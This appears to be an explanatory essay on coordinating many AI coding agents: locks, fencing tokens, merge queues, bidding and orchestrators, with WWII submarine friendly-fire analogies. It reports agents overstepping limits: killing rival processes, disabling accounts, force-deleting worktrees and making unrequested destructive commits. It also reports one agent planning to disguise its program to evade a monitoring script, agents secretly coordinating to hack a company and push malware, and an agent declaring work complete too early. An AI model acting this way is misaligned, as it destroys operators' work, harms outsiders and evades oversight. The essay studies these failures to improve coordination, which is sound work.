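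The agents' transcripts suggest an explanation. An agent with the history often compared the other's edits with its own task, took them for failed attempts at it, and replaced them. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same lines as part of the existing program and built on them. The history identified the other agent's edits but not the task behind them. Knowing who wrote a line therefore does not tell an agent whether to keep it, whereas knowing that a silhouette was German was enough for a U-boat captain to decide whether to fire.

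Overwriting was associated with a lower pass rate for the first agent's task, which passed its tests in 37 per cent of runs with an overwrite and 73 per cent of runs without one. Yet giving the second agent the history barely changed joint success for Claude Opus 4.8. After one hand-off, the rate went from 54 to 50 per cent on contradictory pairs and stayed at 77 per cent on complementary ones. The overwrite count is based on lines of text, so it includes cases where an agent rewrote a passage but preserved what it did.

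Anthropic observed far more aggressive behaviour in an experiment inspired by something it had seen in real use. Three copies of one Claude model had to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. With every model tested, agents began treating the others as deliberate saboteurs within four hours. They disabled one another's accounts and ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its program as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

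This was friendly fire insofar as the agents mistook a conflicting instruction for an attack. But correcting the mistake would not have removed the conflict, because the experimenters had given the agents incompatible tasks. They could not all choose the language of the same program. An operator who assigned such tasks by accident would have to withdraw some of the tasks.

Many agents recognised the situation, explained their conflicting tasks to one another, removed their hostile scripts and asked a human to decide. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in such a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or did not end. More capable agents were not reliably less aggressive. Anthropic found that its Mythos-class models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

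### Incidents outside experiments

There are few documented cases from everyday use, and most are first-hand accounts by people who lost work. These accounts describe interference more often than friendly fire.

*Concurrent autoiter sessions force-pushed each other*, by 孫昊, describes running two agents on the same repository. Both sent their commits to a shared branch, and the second agent's forced update erased the first one's commits. Four files and 30 minutes of work disappeared from the history, although 孫昊 recovered from the collision. Git normally rejects an update that would erase commits, but forcing it bypasses the check. Nothing in the account suggests that the second agent had examined the first one's work and judged it wrong.

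In *claude code ate my repo*, a programmer had ten Claude Code sessions open on one repository when one of them made a commit that deleted 876 files. Nobody had requested the commit, and the session that made it was working on something else. The sessions shared a staging area, the file in which Git records what the next commit will contain, so one session's commit could include changes that another had left there.

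Trying to repair the damage can make it worse. *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes an agent that started several subagents in one folder, where they overwrote one another's edits. The agent then reportedly tried to recover with Git commands that reset the folder, which erased earlier uncommitted work.

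Mergify's *the day my ai agent deleted 29 git worktrees* describes the case closest to friendly fire. A worktree is an extra working copy of a repository, and programmers often give each agent its own so that the agents don't interfere with one another. A user asked an agent to clean up the worktrees and approved its plan without much thought. The agent deleted all 29, including unfinished, uncommitted work. Git won't delete a worktree with uncommitted changes unless the command includes a force option. The agent had needed that option for the first worktree, whose folder was already gone, and then used it for all the rest.

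The worktrees were in a Claude Code folder, so other agents had probably done some of the lost work. The agent treated their unfinished work as rubbish, which fits the definition of friendly fire. But the instruction was to clean up all the worktrees, and a person had approved it, so the agent was not the only one to misjudge what the worktrees contained.

This scarcity is weak evidence that such losses are rare. People seldom publish accounts of losing half an hour's work, and an operator may never notice that one agent erased another's edit. Such problems do turn up in recorded runs that researchers read from beginning to end. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied three coding agents that could start their own subagents. Problems with shared files and merging were one of the four main categories of failure.

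Of the 14 developers interviewed for *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 had divided their code and tasks so that agents would not touch one another's work. One who had let agents overlap in the same repository found that reconciling their changes took longer than doing the tasks one at a time would have.

In the best-known recent incidents involving several agents, the agents worked together instead of undoing each other's work. Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company, and Anthropic agents that coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. Those incidents threatened outsiders, who had good reason to make them public. When agents destroy each other's work, they mostly harm their operator, who may prefer to restore a backup without reporting the incident.

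## Dividing work by rules, without a commander

Most developers in the *ParallelPilot* interviews avoided such losses by keeping each agent in its own part of the code. An operator can set a rule like that beforehand and then leave the agents alone. Other rules govern how agents claim tasks, how their changes enter the shared version, or where they announce what they are doing.

### Fixed areas and the loss of the *Oxley*

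When war broke out in 1939, the British navy had five submarines in a line off Norway to watch for German warships heading for the Atlantic. According to Hezlet's *British and Allied Submarine Operations in World War II*, they lay 12 miles apart and covered a gap that patrol aircraft could not reach. Each captain had his own sector, and no two boats would meet if every captain stayed in his own.

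On the evening of 10 September, HMS *Triton* torpedoed her neighbour, HMS *Oxley*. *The Loss of HMS Oxley 1939* (Smith, 2003) reconstructs the evening from the navy's inquiry papers. *Oxley* had spent the afternoon submerged. Her captain, Harold Bowerman, had allowed for a current but found it stronger than predicted, at 0.8 knots. In five and a half hours, that current would carry a boat more than four miles, over a third of the distance between neighbours. The admiral in charge of the submarines reported that other boats in the line had also struggled to hold their positions. The currents were irregular, and captains rightly avoided surfacing to check their positions where German aircraft might see them.

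The two boats had been in contact by underwater sound at 15:00, when they were about seven miles apart. At about 19:00 *Oxley* got a new reading that put *Triton* only 4,900 yards away. Bowerman thought this improbable and relied on the earlier reading. After surfacing at 20:30 he took bearings and concluded he was still two miles inside the edge of his sector. He still warned the officer of the watch that they might sight *Triton*.

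*Triton*'s captain, Steel, had no such expectation. According to his testimony in *HMS Oxley sunk by HMS Triton*, he wondered whether the dark shape ahead was *Oxley* but dismissed the idea because he had sent *Oxley* his exact position and received an acknowledgement. His signalman challenged the stranger three times by lamp and got no reply. Steel then fired a signal grenade, counted to fifteen and fired two torpedoes. About half a minute later he saw some unreadable flashes, and then one torpedo hit. Bowerman and one other man survived. Hezlet counts 59 dead and writes that *Triton* did receive a reply, but that it was garbled.

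The grenade signal also caused confusion. According to the admiral's report, which Smith quotes, it meant "I assume you to be a friend" and required no answer, but neither boat's officers knew this. Steel waited for a reply, and *Oxley*'s officer of the watch tried to send one with a grenade that failed to go off.

This was friendly fire in the strict sense, of which there is no confirmed case in the records of the German packs. The sectors made a meeting between boats less likely but more dangerous, because a captain who trusts the boundaries has reason to take any stranger in his sector for an enemy. Both captains believed they were in their own sectors. Hezlet considers both boats seriously out of position, while the inquiry blamed only *Oxley*. They may have measured position differently, since Steel's bearings after the sinking put *Triton* 6.8 miles from her assigned point but still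 four miles inside her sector.

The navy then spaced the boats 16 miles apart, which also closed the gap that *Oxley* had left, because four boats at that distance cover the same 48 miles as five boats 12 miles apart. The wider spacing could not protect boats travelling to or from the line. Three days after the sinking, the outbound *Sturgeon* fired three torpedoes at the homebound *Swordfish* and missed. Hezlet blames bad staff work, because nobody had told either boat about the other.

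### Dependencies that cross a boundary

Areas are easier to enforce in software, where a program can refuse any edit outside an agent's own files. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for a feature that runs several coding agents together, advises giving each agent different files so that they don't overwrite each other's work. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a system in which no worker may commit changes to shared files, such as those that list the parts of a package.

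But an agent's work can depend on files or settings that belong to another agent. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case observed with two agents on a live cluster, a group of computers running an online service. A faulty update had left three programs on a bad version. Agent A had to find and repair them, while Agent B had to prepare a "canary" of one of the three, a trial copy that would later receive a little of the live traffic. The canary was supposed to run the same version as the original.

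| Step | Original program | Canary |
|---|---|---|
| A lists the programs to repair | faulty | none |
| B reads the original's version and creates the canary | faulty | faulty |
| A repairs the programs on its list | correct | faulty |

Both agents reported success. A's final check showed the new canary, but A treated it as outside its task. If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have ended up on the correct version.

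Unlike *Oxley*, which had strayed, these agents kept to their areas throughout. Agent A repaired existing programs and agent B only created a new one, so neither broke a rule about who may change what. B made its mistake because it read something that A was about to change. Also barring agents from reading one another's areas would prevent this, but B had to read the original's version to do its job. Lyu and colleagues add that an operator often cannot draw the areas in advance, because agents work out what they need to change as they go.

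### Locks and how they expire

A lock reserves a task or file only while someone is using it, so the operator does not have to divide everything beforehand. The lock files in Carlini's compiler project worked through Git, and teaching slides from UT Austin give the commands for the whole cycle. If two agents claim the same task at once, Git accepts the first claim and rejects the second, because the second agent's copy of the history is out of date. The second agent updates its copy, finds the first agent's claim and picks another task. The first agent does the work, merges in the others' changes, sends its own to the shared repository and deletes the lock.

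Cho and Lee (2026), in *AgentRoom*, gave pairs of agents a tool for claiming files, a message log and a folder that both could edit. The claims are meant to prevent clashes, which would happen a fifth of the time if two agents each picked one of five files at random. On a task to build a financial ledger, a language model judge gave the pairs an average of 0.669 out of 1. Pairs with the same folder and instructions but without the tools scored 0.588, a gap that could be due to chance. The claims were only advisory, so an agent could write to a file without claiming it, and agents typically departed from the rules when a partner stalled.

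Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, advises asking what would happen if a lock failed. Some locks only save effort, so a failure means that two machines do the same job, while others protect data, and a failure can corrupt a file. In a fleet of agents, a simple lock that occasionally fails is good enough for avoiding duplicated effort, but preventing interference calls for a stricter mechanism.

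An agent can also crash while holding a lock, or forget to release it. Anthropic warns that agents in its teams sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which holds up every task that depends on it, and Cursor had trouble with locks in its fleets. The usual remedy is a lease, a lock that expires after a set time. But a lease expires whether the agent has crashed or is just slow. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) used leases of 30 seconds by default. On overloaded machines, the lease sometimes ran out before the model had finished generating its answer, and the system discarded valid work.

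Steel made a similar inference when he took *Oxley*'s silence as proof that the submarine was an enemy. *Oxley*'s signal lamp flashed about half a minute after he fired. Discarding a slow agent's work because it is presumed dead is close to friendly fire, although no agent chooses the target.

### A numbered token

Expiry creates a second danger when a stalled agent resumes without realising that it has lost the lock. Kleppmann describes a remedy called a fencing token, a number that rises each time someone obtains the lock. Every request to the store that holds the file must carry the number, and the store refuses any request with a lower number than one it has already accepted. With Kleppmann's numbers and two agents, it works like this:

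| Event | Token | Highest token the store has accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A obtains the lock and reads the file | 33 | 33 | accepted |
| A stalls and its lease expires | | 33 | |
| B obtains the lock and reads the file | 34 | 34 | accepted |
| B saves its version | 34 | 34 | accepted |
| A resumes and tries to save | 33 | 34 | rejected |

Without the token, A's version would have replaced B's. A could not have prevented this by checking its lease just before saving, because it might stall between the check and the save. The save request can also arrive late. Kleppmann cites an incident at the code-hosting company GitHub in which the network delayed data for about 90 seconds.

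Reads need tokens too, which is why Kleppmann wants the store to check every access. Suppose the store checked tokens only when an agent saved, and A's late save arrived after B had read the file but before B saved. The store would accept A's version with token 33 and then B's with token 34. B's version would erase A's changes because B had never seen them.

The token protects the file, but A still has to redo its version. The token also works only if the store checks the numbers, which an ordinary folder does not do. etcd, a program that other systems use to manage locks, comes with a demonstration of both the lease expiring and the store rejecting the write.

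### What locks cost when the work is slow

Database locks usually last milliseconds, but an agent may need to hold one for minutes. Lyu and colleagues measured the effect of this with ten pairs of office and server tasks, chosen to make the agents conflict. When both agents ran at once without any rule, only 13 per cent of trials ended correctly.

They then tried the standard database method, in which an agent locks everything it reads or changes and keeps the locks until it finishes. Agents read widely before they act, so two could easily end up waiting for each other's locks. The system broke these deadlocks by undoing one agent's work, which happened an average of 0.81 times per trial. On average, the pairs finished only 4 per cent faster than two agents taking turns.

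Another standard method lets both agents run and restarts one if something it has read changes. It was slower than taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

The method that Lyu and colleagues propose sends a notice to an agent when another changes something it has read. The agent then judges whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work. The pairs ran 1.4 times as fast as agents taking turns, for about 15 per cent more tokens. In five trials out of 100, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered. The canary example shows how the methods compare on a single pair of tasks:

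| Method | Time in seconds | Canary's final version |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 | correct |
| Both at once, no rule | 31.8 | faulty |
| Locks | 53.1 | correct |
| Start again after a conflict | 63.7 | correct |
| Notices | 32.8 | correct |

With notices, B learned of A's repair and changed the canary's version with one command. Like the descriptions that helped Xia and colleagues' agents, the notice described a change that had already happened, so B did not have to trust A's plans. However, these pairs of tasks were built to clash, and locks would cause fewer delays in a fleet whose agents seldom touch the same things.

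### Separate copies and a merge queue

Each agent can instead work in its own copy of the project until it has finished. A merge queue then takes the finished changes one at a time, combines each with the latest shared version, runs the tests on the result and accepts the change only if they pass. If they fail, the shared version stays as it was, and the agent can repair the change in its own copy. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* describes a system in which a worker whose change causes a merge conflict has to fetch the latest version, resolve the conflict in its own copy and submit the change again.

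The checks at the end protect the work as much as the separate copies do. Cho and Lee also had pairs of agents work in separate copies and then simply pooled their files, keeping the later version of any file both had written. These pairs scored 0.456 on the ledger task, while a single agent scored 0.544. One agent's main server file had silently replaced the other's.

*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends running tests in each agent's copy and again after the merge. The second run is meant to catch semantic conflicts. In the earlier price example, a queue that had already accepted the cache would reject the bulk-update function only if a test looked up the same price before and after the update. The agent that wrote the function is unlikely to have added such a test, because its copy had no cache.

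A queue can therefore detect only what its checks cover. Carlini found that his agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, so he introduced stricter automatic tests for every commit. He reports that new features and fixes still frequently broke existing features as the compiler approached the limits of the model's abilities.

Testing also takes time. If each change needs ten minutes and the queue tests them one at a time, it can accept at most six an hour. If 16 agents each finish one change an hour, the backlog grows by ten every hour. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* tries to reduce the backlog by using the repository's history to decide which checks to run first. A slow queue can also make agents compete. *Worse Together* (2026) includes a scenario in which agents have to merge their changes before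 a release freezes at minute 105, but the queue cannot process them all by then.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) argues that conflicts compound while agents work in isolation and cannot see what the others are doing. Its alternative keeps all the agents in one workspace and rejects an edit if the file has changed since the agent last read it. The agent then reads the new version and tries again. Conflicts appear one edit at a time, when there is less to redo. But the check covers only the file being edited, so it would miss the fault in the price example if the two functions were in different files.

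Separate copies also don't fully isolate agents from one another. Git worktrees share one underlying repository, and according to the handbook, if a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command in one worktree, the permission can apply in all of them. In Mergify's account, an agent deleted the 29 worktrees. Carlini gave each agent its own container, a sealed-off environment on the computer, which makes it harder for one agent to reach another's unfinished work.

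Some things cannot be copied. An agent working on a live database or cluster changes it immediately, and a queue cannot hold back an email that an agent has already sent. Lyu and colleagues delay such irreversible actions until every agent earlier in a fixed order has finished.

### Bidding for tasks

Agents can also divide tasks by bidding for them. The best-known method is the contract net protocol, which the computer scientist Reid Smith described in 1980. Suppose three coding agents, A, B and C, are working on a website, and A discovers that a fault in the database code is slowing down logins.

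1. A announces the task to B and C. The announcement describes the fault, any skills or access that the work requires, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes.
2. B has already read the database code and bids ten minutes. C would have to read it first and bids forty.
3. A awards the task to B, which fixes the fault and reports the result to A.

B might also announce part of the job, such as writing a test, and take bids from A and C. The agent that announces a task coordinates it until it is finished. Each task therefore has a coordinator, but the fleet does not depend on a single one, and no agent needs an overview of all the work.

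The award settles who will do the work, which agents may fail to do through conversation alone. In *Ripple Effect Protocol*, Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) describe agents that hand a task back and forth because each is waiting for the other to confirm. They doubt that auctions suit agents with different owners, since auctions assume shared objectives and fixed preferences. This objection is weaker for a fleet with one operator.

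Bidding prevents duplicated effort only if a single agent announces each task. If A and C both notice the slow login and describe it differently, they may award the same repair twice. Bidding also relies on the agents' estimates. Carlini says that Claude can't tell time, so a bid in minutes may be little more than a guess. Copies of one model with the same information may submit identical bids, and the announcer then needs a way to break the tie, such as choosing the lowest-numbered agent.

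If the winner stalls, the announcer must decide when to award the task again. This decision involves the same uncertainty as an expired lease and requires the same protection against late results. An award also doesn't specify which files the winner may change, so two agents that have won different tasks can still interfere with each other. Bidding therefore works best together with locks or separate copies.

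### Forty-five agents and a forum

A shared board leaves more decisions to the agents, who post what they are doing or have found, read one another's posts and choose their own work. In an experiment by Anthropic, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same instructions. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

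Anthropic compared agents that had a forum against independent agents, each assigned a particular part of the code. With Claude Opus 4.8, the agents with a forum found 41 flaws. The table gives the results for the other model tested, Claude Mythos Preview, which found far more.

| | Agents with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
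| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

The forum group appears to have been three times as efficient, but Anthropic had confined the independent agents to core directories, and about half of the flaws the forum group found lay outside them. Counting only flaws inside those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable for the tokens spent. Much of the forum group's apparent advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to search elsewhere. To measure the effect of the forum itself, Anthropic would have to let independent agents search anywhere too.

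The two groups found only 12 flaws in common, so the independent agents found nine that the forum group missed. The independent agents had fixed areas, which made them look in places that the forum group passed over because it could go wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. An operator who wants thorough coverage might use both methods.

Although the 45 agents had identical instructions, they built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The amount of duplicated work is unknown, because Anthropic's published totals count only the flaws that the arbiter accepted as new. In another experiment, communication did not produce much variety. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each create something impressive, over half of them built either a compiler or a ray tracer, a program that simulates light to draw images.

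Mistakes also do less harm when agents search for flaws, because an agent that misses one does not disrupt the others' searches. Agents that edit the same code depend more on messages, but in ParallACT they often read them too late to use them. The teams that built fantasy games also had a forum, but the older models still left most of their changes unmerged.

A forum may be more useful for agreeing on rules. In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic suggests a forum could let agents settle on a common procedure, though whether they followed it would depend on their instructions and the model.

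The arbiter in the search for flaws had limited central authority. It didn't tell agents where to search, but it kept duplicates and false reports out of the final count. A merge queue plays a similar role for code, but it uses fixed tests instead of judgment.

### Which design helps with which failure

| Design | Duplicated effort | Interference | Friendly fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed areas | Prevents it if each task lies in one area | Prevents overwriting, but not conflicts through dependencies | Makes it less likely, but a unit that strays may look hostile |
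| Locks | Prevent it if agents use the same name for a task | Prevent simultaneous edits, but need tokens if locks expire | Show that work has an owner, until the lock expires |
| Separate copies with a merge queue | Do not prevent it, but can reveal it at the merge | Stop merge conflicts, and semantic conflicts that the tests detect | Protect unfinished work if other agents cannot reach it |
| Bidding | Prevents it if only one agent announces the task | Has little effect without locks or separate copies | Helps only if agents check who won the task |
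| Shared board | Reduces it if agents read before they choose | Can give warning, but cannot block a harmful change | Can explain unfamiliar work if its owner has posted about it |

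## Putting an orchestrator in charge

Areas, locks and merge queues can keep agents apart, but they leave no agent responsible for the whole task. An orchestrator takes on that responsibility and, unlike a fixed rule, can change the plan when the work goes badly.

### The orchestrator's cycle

Suppose an operator wants the price program described earlier to have both the cache and the function that updates many prices at once. An orchestrator would go through six steps, and the familiar failures can occur at any of them.

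1. It divides the task, giving the cache to worker A and the bulk update to worker B. If both parts leave open how the program should store prices, A and B may each design a storage system, which duplicates effort.
2. It writes a brief for each worker. B's brief has to explain that any function that changes a price must also delete the cached copy. Without that sentence, the two edits interfere exactly as they did when nobody was in charge.
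3. It assigns the parts and states which files each worker may edit. If both may edit the same file, one can overwrite the other.
4. It receives reports. B may truthfully report that all its tests pass, although they ran on a copy of the program that has no cache.
5. It reassigns work. If B goes quiet, the orchestrator may give the function to worker C. If B was only slow, two workers are now writing it.
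6. It combines the results. Suppose B followed its brief and added the line that deletes cached copies. An agent that reviews B's work without having seen the brief may take this line for a mistake, since B's copy has no cache, and remove it. That would be friendly fire.

*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project that translated mathematics into a form a computer can check. The project's orchestrator settled on a similar cycle without being told to. It usually started three to five workers at once, gave each its own files and supervised other work while they ran. It then merged their changes and checked the whole project with a full build. Sometimes it had one worker explore a proof before another attempted it.

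### Cursor's browser

Cursor, the code editor company, tried several ways of organising groups of agents, mostly while building a web browser from scratch. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how the company came to put planners in charge.

At first all the agents were equal. Each looked in a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock was meant to stop two agents from claiming the same task. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Some crashed while holding the lock, and others changed the file without taking the lock.

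Cursor then let agents read the file freely but rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was sturdier, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the project made no progress for long periods. Locks and similar rules could not have fixed this, because they control which agent may take a task but don't require any agent to take a hard one.

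The next design gave the agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and workers completed them without coordinating with one another. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. Hundreds of workers ran at once for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code, with few merge conflicts.

Willison (2026) checked the result in a post with the same title, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. When Cursor announced the browser, its automated checks were failing and it had no build instructions. After Cursor added instructions, Willison got the browser running, and it displayed Google's home page and his own site legibly, with obvious glitches. In a later interview, Lin told Willison that most commits had no merge conflicts because the system divided the work well.

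A fuller account from February, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes more failed designs. In one, a planner wrote the whole plan in advance and an "executor" agent led the workers through it. The slowest worker delayed the others, and agents that had started on a bad approach could not change it until the next cycle. Cursor then had the executor plan as it went, as well as start workers, review and merge their code, and decide when the project was finished. It paused at random, did the workers' jobs itself and declared the project complete too early. Lin concluded that the executor had too many roles at once.

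In the final version, a root planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide it again. Each worker has its own copy of the code and sends one report to the planner that requested the task. The report covers what the worker did, where it departed from its instructions and any concerns. At its peak, this system made about 1,000 commits an hour.

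Even with planners, agents could get in one another's way. When Cursor required every commit to be free of errors, a single typo could stop the system, and many agents would rush to fix it and "trample each other". Carlini's agents had done the same with the kernel bug. Cursor relaxed the requirement and accepted a small, steady number of errors. It suggests that an agent could clean these up before release.

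This is Cursor's report on its own product, and it includes no controlled comparison. Cursor changed models and prompts along with the structure, and it gives no scores for the different designs on the same task. The agents' tendency to avoid hard tasks, for example, may have come as much from the model or its instructions as from the lack of a planner.

### When planners duplicate each other's work

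Cursor ran a closer comparison in July 2026, described in Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. It asked an old and a new version of its system to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Each pair of runs used the same models and time limit. The two versions differed most when Grok 4.5 did both the planning and the work.

| Grok 4.5 run | Old system | New system |
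|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 970 |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 before Cursor paused the run | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages of code | 54 | 9 |

Both systems had planners in charge, but this did not prevent the conflicts. The old run had three separate SQL packages among its 54 packages. Some planners were unaware of one another and designed the same component in different ways. Others knew about each other and repeatedly reversed each other's changes to the same files. Workers in a merge conflict tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own.

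Cursor now requires planners to make design decisions themselves and to ensure that agents working on different parts of the project don't decide the same question. The planners record their decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent resolves merge conflicts. After four hours, the new runs passed 73 to 85 per cent of a hidden test suite, compared with 11 to 77 per cent for the old ones.

The fall in conflicts is less dramatic than it looks because the new system also made far fewer commits, about 1,900 if it kept up the same pace for four hours. On that estimate, conflicts per commit fell from about one to at most a half. Cursor also changed many things at once, including its version-control software, so we can't tell from the comparison which change helped most. It also had no fleet without planners for comparison.

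### A controlled comparison

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison on six benchmarks with up to nine models, testing 260 combinations of model, task and design. They gave every design the same tools and the same total amount of computation, so each agent in a team could use less computation than an agent working alone.

They tested a single agent and four kinds of team. In the independent design, agents worked alone, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator divided the task and checked the workers' results over several rounds. In the decentralised design, the agents debated as equals. The hybrid combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion between workers. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, on five of the benchmarks for all but the hybrid.

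| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Research on the web | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Repairing software | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

An orchestrator helped greatly with financial analysis, which is easy to divide among workers. One could study the news and regulation, another the company's official filings and a third the effect on its operations. But an orchestrator halved the success rate in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and finished. An orchestrator had one worker research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third worker did anything necessary.

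On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, centralising cut success from 34 to 28 per cent, while independent agents reached 35 per cent. Kim and colleagues ran only 20 tasks per combination on this benchmark and the software test, so small differences on either mean little.

On average, teams with an orchestrator succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time, and independent agents 37.0 per cent. But decentralised teams reached 47.7 per cent and a single agent 46.6. Independent agents could also get most of the benefit of an orchestrator by discussing their answers with each other.

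The best-known figures from the comparison are for error amplification. Kim and colleagues report a factor of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. These factors are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Independent teams failed on 63 per cent of tasks and single agents on 53 per cent, so independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. Centralised teams failed almost exactly as often as single agents. The amplification factor by itself also did not significantly predict performance once the analysis accounted for other features of coordination.

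The orchestrator reduced omissions more than duplicated effort. With an orchestrator, agents failed in 8.3 per cent of cases to use something they had already established, compared with 24.1 per cent in independent teams. Kim and colleagues measured redundancy by how similar the agents' outputs were, and it fell only from 0.48 to 0.41. Similar outputs are a rough sign of duplicated effort, since two agents can do different work and describe it in similar words.

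Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The threshold is rough, because decentralised teams still gained a little on office tasks, where a single agent scored 63 per cent. The statistical term behind the threshold also lost significance in a stricter test that treated each benchmark as one group. If the pattern holds, stronger models make an orchestrator less necessary for tasks of this size. The study used 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

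The comparison is only partly relevant to a large fleet. Each team had one problem to solve and usually no more than four agents, so the study didn't test whether an orchestrator can keep a hundred agents from repairing the same fault.

### Later tests with other tasks

Several studies in 2026 also found little or no advantage for an orchestrator. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets, where people bet on future events. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Three independent agents averaged 0.159 at a cost of $0.10 per question, and an orchestrator with three specialists averaged 0.162 at $0.31. On the questions that all the designs completed, the difference was so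 small that confirming it would take more than a million markets. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had expected the orchestrator to improve how well the stated probabilities matched reality, but it made them slightly worse. These results may not apply to programming, because three edits to one program are harder to combine than three forecasts, which can simply be averaged.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that debated questions. Groups with a hierarchy switched back and forth between answers less often but failed about as often overall. Letting the agents look up evidence cut failures from 75 to 36 per cent on two sets of questions. ParallACT gave a similar result for code. Once they knew each other's tasks, agents without an orchestrator did about as well as agents working under one.

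*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) poses the strongest challenge to using an orchestrator. Its agents work without a coordinator. They publish finished pieces of work to a shared store, search it and cite what they build on. Each search returns only a few results, favouring those that other agents have cited most. With the same amount of computing, this design beat one with a coordinator on four kinds of task, including research, mathematical proofs and software repair. On a test of finding contradictions in software manuals, it also kept improving as agents were added, up to 128.

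Qi and colleagues built the winning system, so an outside replication would be valuable. Their agents also worked on one shared question and could reuse any good answer. Agents editing one program have to make all their results fit together, which a store of finished work does not ensure by itself.

Some groups of agents develop a hub without anyone appointing one. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained its agents with rewards for the whole group, and their private messages came to run mainly through a hub. The agents also paid close attention to public messages.

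### What central coordination costs

An orchestrator uses tokens to read the task, write briefs and digest reports. In the forecasting study, it used more than three times as many as independent agents did. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) argues that studies in favour of teams rarely count the orchestrator's tokens, so some of the reported gains may come from using more tokens.

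An operator can reduce the bill by using an expensive model only to plan. In Cursor's SQLite experiment, the workers cost $9,373 when GPT-5.5 did everything and $411 when Opus 4.8 planned and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* attributes the gap almost entirely to price, but by its own figures the cheaper run also used fewer tokens in total, 2.6 billion compared with 14.7 billion. When Fable 5 replaced Opus 4.8 as the planner, planning cost slightly less, but the workers used several times as many tokens and the whole run cost more.

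Delay is harder to avoid, because the workers and the orchestrator may have to wait for each other. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) built a team with a coordinator and specialised roles. It matched other systems on quality and token use but took longer. In a separate test without this structure, they found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents. This is not a reason to choose eight agents, because total tokens still rose with every agent added, and tokens per agent does not measure how much useful work each one did.

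Cursor had an "integrator" agent check and merge everything, which caused delays because hundreds of workers had to wait for one agent. Cursor removed the integrator and let workers resolve conflicts themselves. This saved time, but the SQLite runs later showed that workers were bad at resolving conflicts. The neutral agent that Cursor added steps in only when a conflict occurs, so most changes do not wait for it.

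Reports also fill up the orchestrator's context, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. U-boat Command had a different problem with reports, which helped the Allies find its boats. If 100 workers each send a report of 2,000 tokens, the orchestrator has to read 200,000. If ten subplanners each read ten reports and pass on a 2,000-token summary, it reads only 20,000. But a summary may omit a detail that another part of the project needs, such as the rule about deleting cached prices. Subplanners can also duplicate one another's designs, as Cursor's did. Narrower briefs reduce the problem, because a worker with a small, well-defined task has less to report.

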